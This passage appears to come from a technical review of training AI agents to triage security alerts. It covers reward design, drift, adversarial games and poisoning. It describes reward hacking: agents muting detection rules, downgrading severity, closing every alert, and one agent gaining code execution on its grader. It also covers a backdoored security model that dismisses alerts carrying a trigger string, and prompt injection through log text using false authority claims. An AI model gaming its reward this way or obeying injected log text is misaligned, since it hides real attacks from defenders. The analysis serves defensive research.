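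The reasoning system compares more favorably with the direct-label model on malicious alerts. Its high-confidence "malicious" verdicts were right 98.9% of the time and covered 53.0% of malicious alerts. The direct-label model's medium tier was slightly less precise, at 98.1%, and covered 45.7%. A SOC could use the reasoning system to move alerts to the front of the queue with few mistakes.

Reasoning doesn't seem to have raised overall accuracy. Khanna and colleagues don't report overall accuracy for the direct-label model, but at its loosest thresholds it correctly identified 75.6% of benign alerts and 88.6% of malicious ones. Because 39% of the test alerts were benign, the model classified at least 83.5% of all test alerts correctly, compared with 82.6% for the reasoning system.

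The researchers attribute the drop in benign precision to the model's lower accuracy in the test week, but the mix of alerts had also changed. The direct-label results imply that at least 51% of validation alerts were benign, compared with about 39% in the test week. That change alone would have lowered precision from 98.0% to 96.8% or less, because more of the alerts were malicious and could be closed by mistake. The change in mix can't explain why the share of benign alerts closed also fell, from 80.0% to 64.8%. A threshold set on one fortnight's alerts may therefore fail the following week, so a SOC needs to keep checking precision after deployment.

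### The numeric rules that CrowdStrike rejected

Khanna and colleagues first scored instructions by accuracy alone, and the prompt search produced a list of numeric rules that reached 87.5% accuracy. One rule classified an alert as benign if the prevalence score, which measures how widely the file occurs, was 70 or more.

The researchers rejected these instructions and changed the score. A judge model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including how many fields it covered and whether it avoided rigid thresholds. The search then multiplied each set's accuracy by its lowest rating. Rules with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.5 would score 0.44, while balanced instructions with 72% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.9 would score 0.65. Under the winning instructions, no single field should decide the outcome, and the model was 72.0% accurate before any further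 training.

Khanna and colleagues argued that the rules gave analysts unhelpful explanations, failed on exceptions and made confidence hard to estimate.

The second objection is the most serious. Attackers also use the tools that come with Windows, which are on almost every machine, so a rule that closes alerts about common files will close some alerts about real attacks. But a SOC can measure how often each rule was right on past alerts, remove the inaccurate rules and use the accuracy rates as confidence scores. The published results include no confidence model trained on the rule-based verdicts, so the third objection remains untested.

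The first objection depends on what an explanation is for. "Closed because the file is common" gives an analyst little information, but it is the actual reason for the verdict. A fluent paragraph of reasoning is easier to accept, but it may not describe what produced the verdict. Some self-training examples were analyses written to justify a label the model already had, which trains the model to justify answers as well as find them.

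The rules may also have worked because two of the fields summarise past experience. One gives the accuracy of the detection method, and the other the percentage of its detections that turned out to be threats. As with the SIEM category in Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, a simple rule on such a field can reuse thousands of earlier verdicts. This is a legitimate way to classify routine alerts if the field contains only information from before the alert.

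After self-training and 8,000 steps of GRPO on 32 high-end GPUs, the reasoning model scored 87.7% on validation data, almost the same as the rules had scored at the start. The later reward also didn't discourage the model from using those rules. The judge had checked only the instructions for them, and GRPO rewarded any well-formed response with the right verdict. The model could therefore have relearned the same cut-offs while describing them in the balanced language of its prompt. This could be tested by changing only the prevalence score in an alert and seeing whether the verdict flips at a fixed value.

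CrowdStrike calls the rules "brittle numeric shortcuts" that don't generalise. Neither publication reports how the rules performed in the test week, when the reasoning model itself lost more than four points. The researchers also don't compare their system with an ordinary decision-tree classifier using the same fields. Until someone runs those tests, the rules look like a strong baseline that needs little compute and has a known weakness, and there isn't enough evidence to call them a harmful shortcut.

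### Rewarding the choice of the next query

CrowdStrike's model receives all its evidence at the start. When a model has to search for evidence, its choice of queries can decide the verdict, as Tsegai and colleagues found in their recorded investigations. One common kind of agent, which uses each result to choose its next query, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five standard methods they tested, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that found no records.

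Having the agent review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One method changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The first method made most of its changes without new evidence, which suggests that agents need better searches more than they need to review their answers.

*I2C-GRPO* presents a way to train the choice of queries without running a whole investigation for each attempt. It works from saved, unfinished investigations:

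1. A language model investigates the training alerts. The researchers cut each record at every point where the model had to choose its next step, which gives 1,536 unfinished investigations.
2. For each one, three large models propose next steps. Another model extracts the separate findings that these steps aim at, such as "a compromised machine contacted this host".
3. A panel of three models ranks the findings by importance, and the average ranks produce an ordered checklist.
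4. The model in training, which has 4 billion parameters, writes eight possible next steps. A matching model marks which findings on the checklist each step targets.
5. GRPO updates the model using the resulting rewards.

Each finding's weight is the square of its position counted from the bottom of the checklist. On a checklist of five, the weights are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, for a total of 55. A step that targets the first and third findings gets a reward of 34/55, or 0.62. A step that targets the second, third and fourth gets 29/55, or 0.53, although it covers more findings. With equal weights, the second step would get the higher reward, 0.6 against 0.4.

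Any response that asks a question earns another 0.2, and a response in the correct format earns 0.05. On a five-item checklist, the question bonus is worth 11 of the 55 points, which is more than the third finding is worth.

Training never runs the queries. This saves a lot of computation, but the reward then depends on what a query is meant to find rather than what it would return. A search for the right evidence in the wrong hour could earn the full reward even though it would return nothing. The reward therefore can't correct the empty searches that preceded so many of the wrong dismissals in Tsegai and colleagues' study.

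The matching model also credits findings that appear in the written reasoning, whether or not the evidence supports them. A response could earn the maximum by asserting all five findings on a checklist without establishing any of them. *I2C-GRPO* acknowledges this weakness, and the researchers didn't track whether responses grew longer or listed more findings during training.

The checklists come entirely from language models, and no human analyst checked the rankings. When one of the ranking models ordered the same checklists 20 times, with the findings shuffled each time, the agreement between its rankings averaged 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Such differences matter because the weights are squared, so moving a finding from first place to third on a five-item list lowers its value from 0.45 to 0.16.

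Even so, the researchers had reason to prefer a checklist to a general score. They had first asked a judge model to rate each step on a numeric scale, but found the ratings depended too much on wording. Deciding whether a step targets a particular finding is easier. The matching model they chose gave largely the same answers when it repeated the task, though those answers could still be wrong.

### Results on denial-of-service alerts

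The researchers tested the trained model in complete investigations of 1,400 alerts from a public dataset, 400 of them from denial-of-service attacks. The model had trained on data from a different network. Three larger, untrained agents gathered the initial evidence, ran the model's queries and reviewed its conclusions.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R for the "malicious" verdict as 2PR/(P + R). The trained model had an average F1 of 0.869 over three training runs. Its false-positive rate was 4.9%, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini in the same role. The counts in the table are calculated from the average precision and recall.

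| Model and reward | F1 | Attacks missed (of 400) | False positives (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training | 0.701 | 96 | 164 |
| Question and format bonuses only | 0.308 | 200 | 701 |
| Squared weights, ranking reversed | 0.749 | 105 | 92 |
| Equal weights | 0.810 | 78 | 73 |
| Squared weights, no question bonus | 0.769 | 50 | 160 |
| Full reward | 0.869 | 55 | 49 |

The trained model still missed about 55 attacks, or 13.7%. It missed fewer than GPT-5-mini and raised less than a third as many false positives, so it was better however the two errors are weighted.

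The ranking seems to have helped, because reversing it nearly doubled both kinds of error. The small question bonus mattered at least as much. Without it, the model raised more than three times as many false positives, about as many as GPT-5-mini, but missed five fewer attacks. Investigations averaged 3.7 steps with the bonus and 3.1 without it, and the extra questions probably revealed harmless explanations for suspicious traffic. But asking more questions wasn't enough on its own. The model that received only the bonuses averaged 4.5 steps and had a lower F1 than the 0.444 it would have gotten by flagging every alert.

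The false-positive rate is a better guide to real workload than F1, because 29% of the test alerts were attacks. In the SOC from the earlier examples, with 50 attacks among 10,000 daily alerts, the same rates would mean catching 43 attacks and escalating about 488 harmless alerts. Only 8% of the escalated alerts would be real attacks, and six analysts could examine little more than half of all the escalated alerts.

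These results apply only to denial-of-service alerts. The training data came from a staged campaign of break-ins that ended in a flood of traffic, and the test attacks were simple floods of web requests. Such attacks are noisy and repetitive, unlike the theft of a password or a quiet search through files. The study also didn't test a classifier that used only the detection rule's ID number. If a few rules account for most of the attack alerts, as in Tsegai and colleagues' data, such a classifier might do as well without any investigative questions.

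The study can't show whether step rewards work better than outcome rewards either, because none of the other training methods it compared rewarded a correct final verdict. Those methods imitated larger models or used their judgements. All 616 training alerts were labelled, so verdicts could have been rewarded. That would have required a complete investigation for every attempt, which the method avoids, but even a small experiment would have shown how much accuracy is lost by avoiding it.

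### Combining verdicts with steps

Some designs use both kinds of reward. *VULPO* (2025), which trains language models to find security flaws in software, gives credit for locating a flaw and explaining its cause, but only if the final verdict is right. Among attempts with the right verdict, those with better explanations earn more. In triage, the same rule could stop a model from earning reward for good questions when it then dismisses a real attack. But when every attempt at a hard alert ends in the wrong verdict, the model gets no credit for the steps it got right.

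*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a set of investigation exercises on security logs, gives credit for partial progress. A correct answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent earns 0.4 for finding the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on, with each value 0.4 times the previous one. Partial credit totals less than 0.67, so a correct answer always earns more. The agent queries a real database and is scored on what it reports finding, so a search that finds nothing earns no credit.

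This method requires a known path from the alert to the answer. A SOC could reconstruct such paths from past incidents, but a harmless alert has no attack to trace. Rewarding steps along these paths can therefore teach an agent to follow an attack, but teaches it little about how much evidence is enough to close an alert.

Citing the right evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In addition to scoring the verdict, Canale's reward gave up to half a point for citing log entries that belonged to the attack and subtracted points for citing entries that didn't exist. After one GRPO run, every entry the model cited for unfamiliar types of attack was part of the attack, but the model still closed 86% of those alerts as benign.

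## How a wrong reward produces unsafe shortcuts

Canale's model closed most unfamiliar attack alerts while citing the right evidence, which is consistent with a reward that favored closing too often. Such a reward would be misspecified, meaning that what it measures differs from what the SOC wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the designer's real preferences.

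Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward but makes the real result worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They prove that this almost never holds. If an agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, and the two rewards rank policies differently, the substitute is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. The proof shows that a harmful policy exists, though training may never find it.

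*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which a trained policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a chosen baseline policy. In triage, the baseline could be the SOC's current practice. If the analysts used to miss ten attacks and the agent misses five for the same workload, the agent is not hacking its reward, even though that reward is imperfect.

Triage rewards are misspecified for three main reasons, and each needs a different fix. One is that the reward has the right terms but the wrong weights. An example may be the false-positive-averse profile that Sahay and colleagues tested, which missed half the attacks in simulated traffic.

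A reward can also rely on a proxy that the agent can manipulate, such as a count of open critical alerts when the agent can edit the severity field. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in agents that repair computer systems. Some passed the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix, and in an early version of one task an agent gained the ability to run code on the machine that graded it.

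The remaining cause is an outcome that nobody observes, such as a missed attack that the SOC never discovers and so never penalises.

### The muted rule

Suppose a security operations center (SOC) receives 1,000 alerts, of which 5 are real attacks, and analysts examine all of them. One noisy detection rule raised 602 of the alerts, 600 harmless and 2 real. If an agent mutes that rule, all 602 alerts are closed unread. False positives then fall from 995 to 395, a 60% reduction, but recall falls from 100% to 60%. With a reward of −1 for each false positive, muting the rule raises the agent's total reward by 600, with no penalty for the two missed attacks.

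Adding a penalty for misses doesn't help if the penalty is too small. Muting the rule avoids 600 false positives and misses two attacks, so it increases the reward unless a miss is penalized more than 300 times as heavily as a false positive. The table compares four policies when that ratio is 0, 20 and 499. The last ratio comes from the earlier estimate of $4,990 per miss and $10 per escalation. The third policy uses a lookup that clears 500 of the rule's 600 harmless alerts and neither of its two attacks.

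| Policy | False positives | Attacks caught | Reward, no miss penalty | Reward, penalty 20 | Reward, penalty 499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 995 | 5 | −995 | −995 | −995 |
| Mute the rule | 395 | 3 | −395 | −435 | −1,393 |
| Look up each of the rule's alerts | 495 | 5 | −495 | −495 | −495 |
| Close everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −2,495 |

With a penalty of 20, which sounds strict, the agent scores highest by closing every alert. With a penalty of 499, the lookup scores highest, and muting is worse than leaving the rule alone. This ranking depends on the SOC discovering the attacks it missed. If it discovers only half of them, muting scores −894 on average, which is again better than escalating everything but still worse than the lookup.

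Removing muting from the allowed actions isn't enough either. An agent rewarded for fewer false positives can close the same 602 alerts one at a time, so closing has to be restricted too. If the agent may close an alert only after the lookup has cleared it, the best available score is −495 in all three columns, and the agent catches all five attacks. The miss penalty then no longer matters, but under all three rewards the agent could still close any attack that the lookup wrongly cleared.

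### Six shortcuts

In the table, "observed in triage" means the behaviour appeared in a triage experiment after training on that kind of reward. "Derived" means the behaviour follows from the reward, but the evidence here doesn't include a trained triage agent doing it.

| Shortcut | Reward term that favours it | Visible sign | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nearly everything | Credit for correct closures, weak miss penalty | Closures rise among known attacks as well as harmless alerts | Calculate the closing threshold before training; limit what the agent may close | Observed in triage |
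| Closing early to save time | Charge per query or minute | Less evidence behind closures than behind escalations | Require evidence of a harmless cause | Observed in related systems |
| Muting a noisy rule | Penalty per false positive | Alerts stop while the matching activity continues | Remove the action, or add another detector for the same attacks | Observed in related systems |
| Lowering severity | Penalty for late high-severity alerts | Downgrades cluster before deadlines | Base the reward on a severity the agent can't edit | Derived |
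| Escalating everything to avoid blame | Miss penalty with no charge for analysts' time | Precision falls to the share of attacks among all alerts | Charge for analysts' time or fix the number of slots | Derived |
| Copying the tool's severity label | Reward for agreeing with the label | Changing only the label changes the verdict | Score against analysts who did not see the label | Derived |

Canale's simulation is the main evidence for the closing shortcut. The six GRPO runs closed more attack alerts of unfamiliar types, and they also closed 14% to 34% of attack alerts of familiar types, up from 11%. They closed 94% to 99% of false positives, up from 89%, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have seen an improvement.

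In a separate experiment, where training covered every attack type, GRPO lowered wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. GRPO therefore raised one model's rate of wrongful closures and lowered another's to a similar range, as expected if the reward favours a particular rate of closing. Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the models always stated the same confidence, which made it impossible to test.

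A model can also close every alert without any reward training. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), a Gemma model that saw only the alert and an overview of the logs judged every case "benign", including the attacks. A SOC should therefore compare the model's closures before and after training rather than assume the reward is at fault.

The same caution applies to early closing. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of their five standard agents had less evidence when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. An agent that chose each query from the previous result averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. For an agent that wrote itself checking questions, the averages were 1.68 and 2.55. No reward had trained these agents to hurry. Training did make the malware scanner described earlier hasty when its reward for a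 correct verdict was large. *I2C-GRPO* has a different weakness. It scores single steps and never directly trains the model when to stop.

The procedure that cut misses to 3.1% in Tsegai and colleagues' test also prevents early closing. It closes an alert only when it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It sent analysts 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the standard agents, and about 218 of the 230 alerts it sent were attacks.

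The evidence on muting comes from a hand-written formula, not a trained agent. One of Canale's scoring systems divides a signal's weight by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so a signal whose rule fires 300 times a day keeps 1/31 of its weight. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. False positives rose only from 38.0 to 38.5 a day, so the drop in recall did not show in the workload figures. Adding a classifier that reads the program file itself raised recall to 0.93.

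Canale also tested rules with per-machine and per-user exceptions, like those SOCs add to silence known false alarms. Recall was 0.85 on attack types that existed when the rules were tuned and 0.22 on types written later. This gap can't be attributed entirely to the exceptions, because the rules themselves were written with the older attacks in mind.

If the penalty is 10 points for a late critical alert and 1 point for a late low-severity alert, an agent can reduce its penalty by 9 points by relabeling a critical alert as low-severity, without investigating it. The reward in the live trial at ArtResilia avoided this problem because a wrong downgrade gained the agent nothing unless the analyst accepted it.

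An agent penalised only for missed attacks has an escalation threshold of zero, so it escalates every alert. The closest observed example again comes from a model without reward training. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, GPT-5-mini recognised every malicious case but consistently labelled the harmless ones uncertain. If "uncertain" alerts go to an analyst, that agent saves no work.

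In the first stage of training, Ghifiardi and Rachman's PPO policy received a reward based on the SIEM's alert category, which encouraged the shortcut of copying that category. The policy can't have learned this shortcut, because copying the category would have ranked the alerts almost perfectly, and the policy did no better than chance.

Liu and Wang designed their simulated alerts to make copying useless. The written procedure doesn't reveal the answer, and several harmless causes look like attacks until the agent runs the right query. For production data, Ghifiardi and Rachman suggest checking whether the SIEM's categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

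### Reward experiments in simulated network defence

More systematic experiments on reward design come from simulated network defence, where an agent protects machines instead of judging alerts. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) used the Yawning Titan simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and spreads to its neighbours. It attacks in 90% of time steps, and every attack succeeds. The defender can scan the network or restore one machine per step, and in half the experiments it can also place a decoy.

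They compared three rewards:

- **Clean network:** +1 for each step that ends with no compromised machine.
- **Per machine:** −1 for each machine compromised at the end of a step.
- **Total loss:** −1 for each step that ends with every machine compromised.

For each setting, they trained 25 agents with PPO and tested each one on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare agents with different rewards, they counted compromised machines during each step as well as at its end, because the reward does not reflect an attack if the defender restores the machine in the same step. The table gives the average count for 50 machines, where lower is better.

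| Actions and order of play | Clean network | Per machine | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, attacker first | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| No decoys, defender first | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |
| Decoys, attacker first | 0.90 | 12.53 | 22.84 |
| Decoys, defender first | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |

The clean-network reward did best in three of the four settings. In the fourth, a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker happened to be idle, so the agent rarely received a reward to learn from.

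These results are weaker evidence about misspecification than they seem, because the per-machine reward described an acceptable goal but was harder to learn from. When the attacker moves first, restoring each machine as soon as it is compromised earns the highest possible score under both the clean-network and the per-machine reward. Without decoys, all 25 agents trained on the clean-network reward found this policy, but only 2 of the 25 trained on the per-machine reward did.

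The follow-up, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), tested a reward that does seem to have steered agents wrongly. It used CAGE 2, a popular simulated company network in which the attacker has to pass through user machines and then enterprise machines to reach an operational server. The standard reward subtracts 10 when the attacker disrupts that server, 1 per step for each compromised enterprise machine, 0.1 per step for each compromised user machine, and 1 for each restoration. Restoring a user machine therefore loses as many points as leaving it compromised for ten steps. The table shows averages per 100-step episode.

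| | Standard reward | Clean-network reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restorations of enterprise machines | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Attacker's privileged access, user machines | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Attacker's privileged access, enterprise machines | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Agents with the standard reward mostly left user machines alone and fought the attacker one stage later. Agents with no penalty for restoring machines restored them less often overall, about 66 times per episode compared with 86, because they stopped the attacker earlier.

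Bates and colleagues conclude that the clean-network reward fits the aims of network defence better. But agents trained with it let the attacker disrupt the server about nine times as often as agents trained with the standard reward, and their worst results were worse. For an organisation that depends on that server, the standard reward may have produced the better agent. The dispute is partly about what the defender should want, which no training method can settle.

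Another agent in the same study received only one kind of reward, −1 when the attacker disrupted the server. It suffered 4.93 disruptions per episode, the most of any agent. Bates and colleagues explain that such penalties become rarer as the defence improves, which gives the agent less to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, since almost five penalties per episode is still frequent feedback. A triage agent whose only reward is a penalty for missed attacks could also learn poorly.

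The clean-network reward doesn't transfer easily to a SOC because it depends on whether the network is actually clean. This can be checked in a simulator, but SOC analysts know only that they haven't found an attacker. An agent rewarded for each day without a known compromise could close every alert and keep collecting rewards until somebody discovered the damage. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison score uses information unavailable in production, and that their sparse rewards work partly because every episode starts with a clean network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) also favours sparse rewards where agents can learn from them, and advises designers to document why they chose their rewards.

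### Are these just tuning errors?

Failures caused by wrong weights are largely ordinary tuning errors that a better metric would reveal and a new weight would fix. For example, the 40% threshold for closing alerts in Canale's reward follows from the published payoffs, so a few lines of algebra would have revealed it before training. Some other apparent failures are not errors. At ten minutes per alert, muting the rule saves about 100 analyst-hours, and a SOC could reasonably accept missing its two attacks if they were minor.

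A metric is less likely to expose an unsafe shortcut when it comes from the same source as the reward. If an agent can edit severity labels, a dashboard built on those labels will look healthy too. Metrics based on analysts' verdicts miss attacks among the closed alerts unless someone audits those alerts. Canale could identify the wrongful closures only because the simulation supplied the true answer for every alert, including attack types left out of training. Adding a fivefold penalty for closing an attack to the reward then gave mixed results.

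Early agreement between the reward and the real goal also offers little protection. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulations where the two were positively correlated, and only one of its four environments had a negative correlation. In triage, rewarding the agent for closing more alerts helps while it is learning to recognise obvious false alarms, but can become harmful once the easy alerts are gone. Better metrics are therefore enough only where the SOC has labels that the agent can't influence, for both closed and escalated alerts.

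### Testing the repairs

Restricting the agent's actions is the best-supported safeguard. Canale first let Google's Gemini models close any alert they judged harmless with at least 70% confidence. The models removed 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue entirely. A later design sent rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

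In that design, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. A model that closed every alert it could would have hidden only the other 25, or 20%. The small model lost 15 of those 25 after one pass of supervised training, 4 after GRPO and none after a second supervised pass. Gemini 4 lost none and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations. The later design also spread the evidence of an attack over several alerts, so the results aren't due to the restriction alone. *REFINE* starts from a similar rule, under which analysts handle every alert by default and the agent may dismiss only those that are safe to close.

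The case for penalising irreversible acts rests more on reasoning than on triage experiments. Suppose the 1,000 alerts in the muting example recur every day, with a penalty of 20 for each miss. Muting then gains 560 points a day compared with escalating everything, which outweighs a one-off penalty of 1,000 within two days. To deter muting, the penalty has to recur for as long as the rule stays muted. An expiry date has a similar weakness, since an agent with the same reward will renew the mute unless a person intervenes or new evidence changes its decision. The restoration penalty in CAGE 2 also suggests that penalising a disruptive act can lead an agent to avoid it where it would do the most good.

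Human approval prevents some errors but slows the response. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes and needed 6 human reviews a day. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but the median rose to 28.7 minutes and the workload to 76 reviews a day.

Muting requires fewer approvals because one decision covers hundreds of alerts, but the approver can't easily check that decision by sampling. An approver who examines a random 50 of the rule's 602 alerts has an 84% chance of missing both attacks. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, the approver would have to examine about 411 alerts, which is most of the work that muting was supposed to save. The approver can learn more by checking whether another rule would catch the same attacks.

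## Attackers and networks that change

Even with a sound reward and tightly restricted actions, a triage policy can fail when alerts stop resembling the ones it learned from. This change is called drift. Some of it is unintentional, as when the company installs new software, staff change their habits, or attacks become more or less common. Attackers also cause drift when they learn what the SOC investigates and do something else. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that it affects harmless activity as well as attacks.

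### The same policy with a different share of attacks

The triage system in the earlier examples catches 90% of real attacks and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts. The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the number of real attacks among 10,000 daily alerts.

| Real attacks | Caught | False positives | Precision of "malicious" verdicts | Attacks closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | about 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
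| 50 | 45 | about 498 | 8.3% | 5 |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 48.6% | 50 |

If attacks fell from 50 a day to 5, almost every escalation would be a false alarm, and analysts might conclude that the policy had stopped working. If attacks rose to 500, precision would look excellent even though the system was closing alerts for ten times as many real attacks as before. If the system outputs calibrated probabilities, Elkan's base-rate correction can adjust them for such a change without retraining.

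Other changes alter the two rates themselves. Even subtle shifts in normal traffic can sharply raise false positives, according to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026). Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tested it on files from the next eleven months. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A SOC that tracked only the AUC would have missed this increase, because the AUC never fell below 0.9986.

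New kinds of attack reduced performance far more than changes in normal activity did. Because its tuned rules were weak against new attacks, Canale's complete triage pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of types written later (17%). A simulated product launch, reorganisation and holiday raised one detection method's false positives only from 30 to 35 a day.

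### Triage as a game

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, trained a defender and an attacker against each other. Their simulation repeats four steps every half hour:

1. Ordinary activity raises harmless alerts.
2. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting and chooses attacks within a budget of effort.
3. The attacks add their own alerts to the queue.
4. The defender decides how many alerts of each type to investigate, within its own budget, and picks them at random within each type.

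Investigating one alert is enough to expose an attack. If the defender investigates none of an attack's alerts, the defender loses points based on the attack's severity, and the attacker gains the same number.

In the main experiment, harmless activity raised about 91,800 alerts per half hour, and the defender could investigate 500 to 1,500. The attacker had 120 minutes of effort to spend on seven kinds of attack, which took 20 to 120 minutes each.

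Two of these attacks show why a predictable defender loses. A web attack adds 6 alerts to about 1,600 harmless ones labelled "bad traffic", and a denial-of-service attack adds 24 to about 4,000 labelled "policy violation". With 1,000 investigations, the chances of catching each attack are:

| Where the investigations go | Web attack caught | Denial of service caught |
|---|---|---|
| All on bad traffic | 99.7% | 0% |
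| All on policy violations | 0% | 99.9% |
| All on one type, chosen by coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| 500 on each | 89% | 96% |

If the defender always watches bad traffic, the attacker switches to denial of service, then switches back if the defender follows. Splitting the budget works much better here than a coin toss, but an even split across all seven alert types would catch the web attack only 43% of the time. The defender therefore needs a way to work out which splits to use and how often.

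Tong and colleagues found these splits with a procedure called double oracle:

1. Each side starts with a simple policy that spreads its budget evenly.
2. A program estimates the defender's loss for every pairing of the two sides' policies. It then calculates how often each side should use each of its policies, so that the opponent's best reply does the least harm.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new defender policy against the attacker's current mix, and a new attacker policy against the defender's. The defender's network outputs a share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's outputs a probability for each attack.
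4. The program adds both policies to the lists and returns to step 2. It stops when neither new policy does noticeably better than the existing mix.

This usually took fewer than 15 rounds. The result is a mixed policy, a list of trained policies with a probability for each. The SOC draws one policy every half hour, after the alerts have arrived. The attacker may know the probabilities but not the draw, and because each draw is independent, past draws don't help the attacker predict the next one. If both sides used fixed strategies in such a contest, they might never reach a stable pair. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that such a pair need not exist in a related monitoring game.

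### What the experiments found

The mixed policy did about 50% better than an even split, which did much better than following the priorities built into Suricata, the intrusion detection system that raised the alerts. The priority order failed because the top-priority types in the game produced about 48,100 harmless alerts per half hour, enough to use up the whole budget, and four of the seven attacks raised no alerts of those types.

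The mixed policy performed only about 5% worse when the estimate of the attacker's budget was wrong. It also beat the alternatives against attackers who spread their effort evenly or chose the most damaging attacks first.

In a second experiment, on credit-card fraud, the mixed policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, including two older game-theoretic methods. But one of the older methods did 8% to 13% better than the mixed policy against the attacker who chose the most damaging fraud. Preparing for a clever attacker can therefore reduce performance against a less clever one.

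These results are good evidence that attackers can exploit a fixed priority order. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a working SOC, because the defender knew which alerts each attack would raise, the attacker could choose from only seven attacks, and every investigation of an attack's alert succeeded. The intrusion experiment also didn't test a fixed split optimised against a responding attacker, so it is unclear how much randomness contributed.

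Later research has mostly changed the game-theoretic model or the learning algorithm. *SAC-AP* (2022) applied another reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, to alert prioritisation. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (2025), an agent standing in for the analyst estimates the attacker's next move before choosing its own. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) has the defender intervene at random times against an attacker who may know the defender's strategy.

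*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives the clearest support for calculating a mix. When each side used reinforcement learning only to find its best response to the other, the strategies cycled and the defender's costs oscillated. An equilibrium strategy was steadier. Ndichu and colleagues still list robustness against attackers as a persistent gap in the field.

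### Floods and false feedback

An attacker can also target the triage system, for example by flooding it with decoy alerts. In the running example, six analysts who pick escalated alerts at random reach about 24 real attacks a day. If the system also escalates 1,000 decoys, they reach about 8.

A flood can also distort what the system learns. Suppose 8 of 400 alerts of one kind (2%) are real, and the system escalates anything above 1%. If 4,000 decoys of the same kind arrive, the share of real alerts falls to 0.18%, and a system that learns from this data will start closing every alert of that kind. Counting near-identical alerts as one would reduce both effects.

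The on-call agent that Shah and colleagues tested coped fairly well with a limited flood, but their simulated attacker didn't interfere with its training.

Poisoned feedback is wrong training data that an attacker has planted or caused. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a team that adopts a fine-tuned language model because it scores higher on a security benchmark. Someone has trained the model to dismiss any alert containing a certain string, which an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal. *WAPP* (2026) filters out untrusted traffic before learning web firewall rules from live traffic. A triage system can similarly leave unchecked closures out of its training data, as AACT does with its own closures.

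### Misleading text in logs

A language model that triages alerts has to read text written by attackers, such as web addresses and attempted usernames. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added four kinds of misleading text to synthetic attack logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, an older small model. An attempt counted as successful if the model called the attack benign, left it out of a summary or played it down, or advised no action.

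The table gives the average success rate across all kinds of text and tasks, then the rate for the most effective kind of text in each task.

| Defence | Average | Verdicts, worst case | Summaries, worst case | Advice, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
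| Marked, with a fixed set of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include kinds of attack text that almost never succeeded. A direct order to ignore earlier instructions never changed a verdict, while false claims of authority often did. An attacker would use whatever works, and against those attacks the defence with the best average protected verdicts the least of the three. Each rate comes from 120 attack logs, so differences of less than about 9 points mean little.

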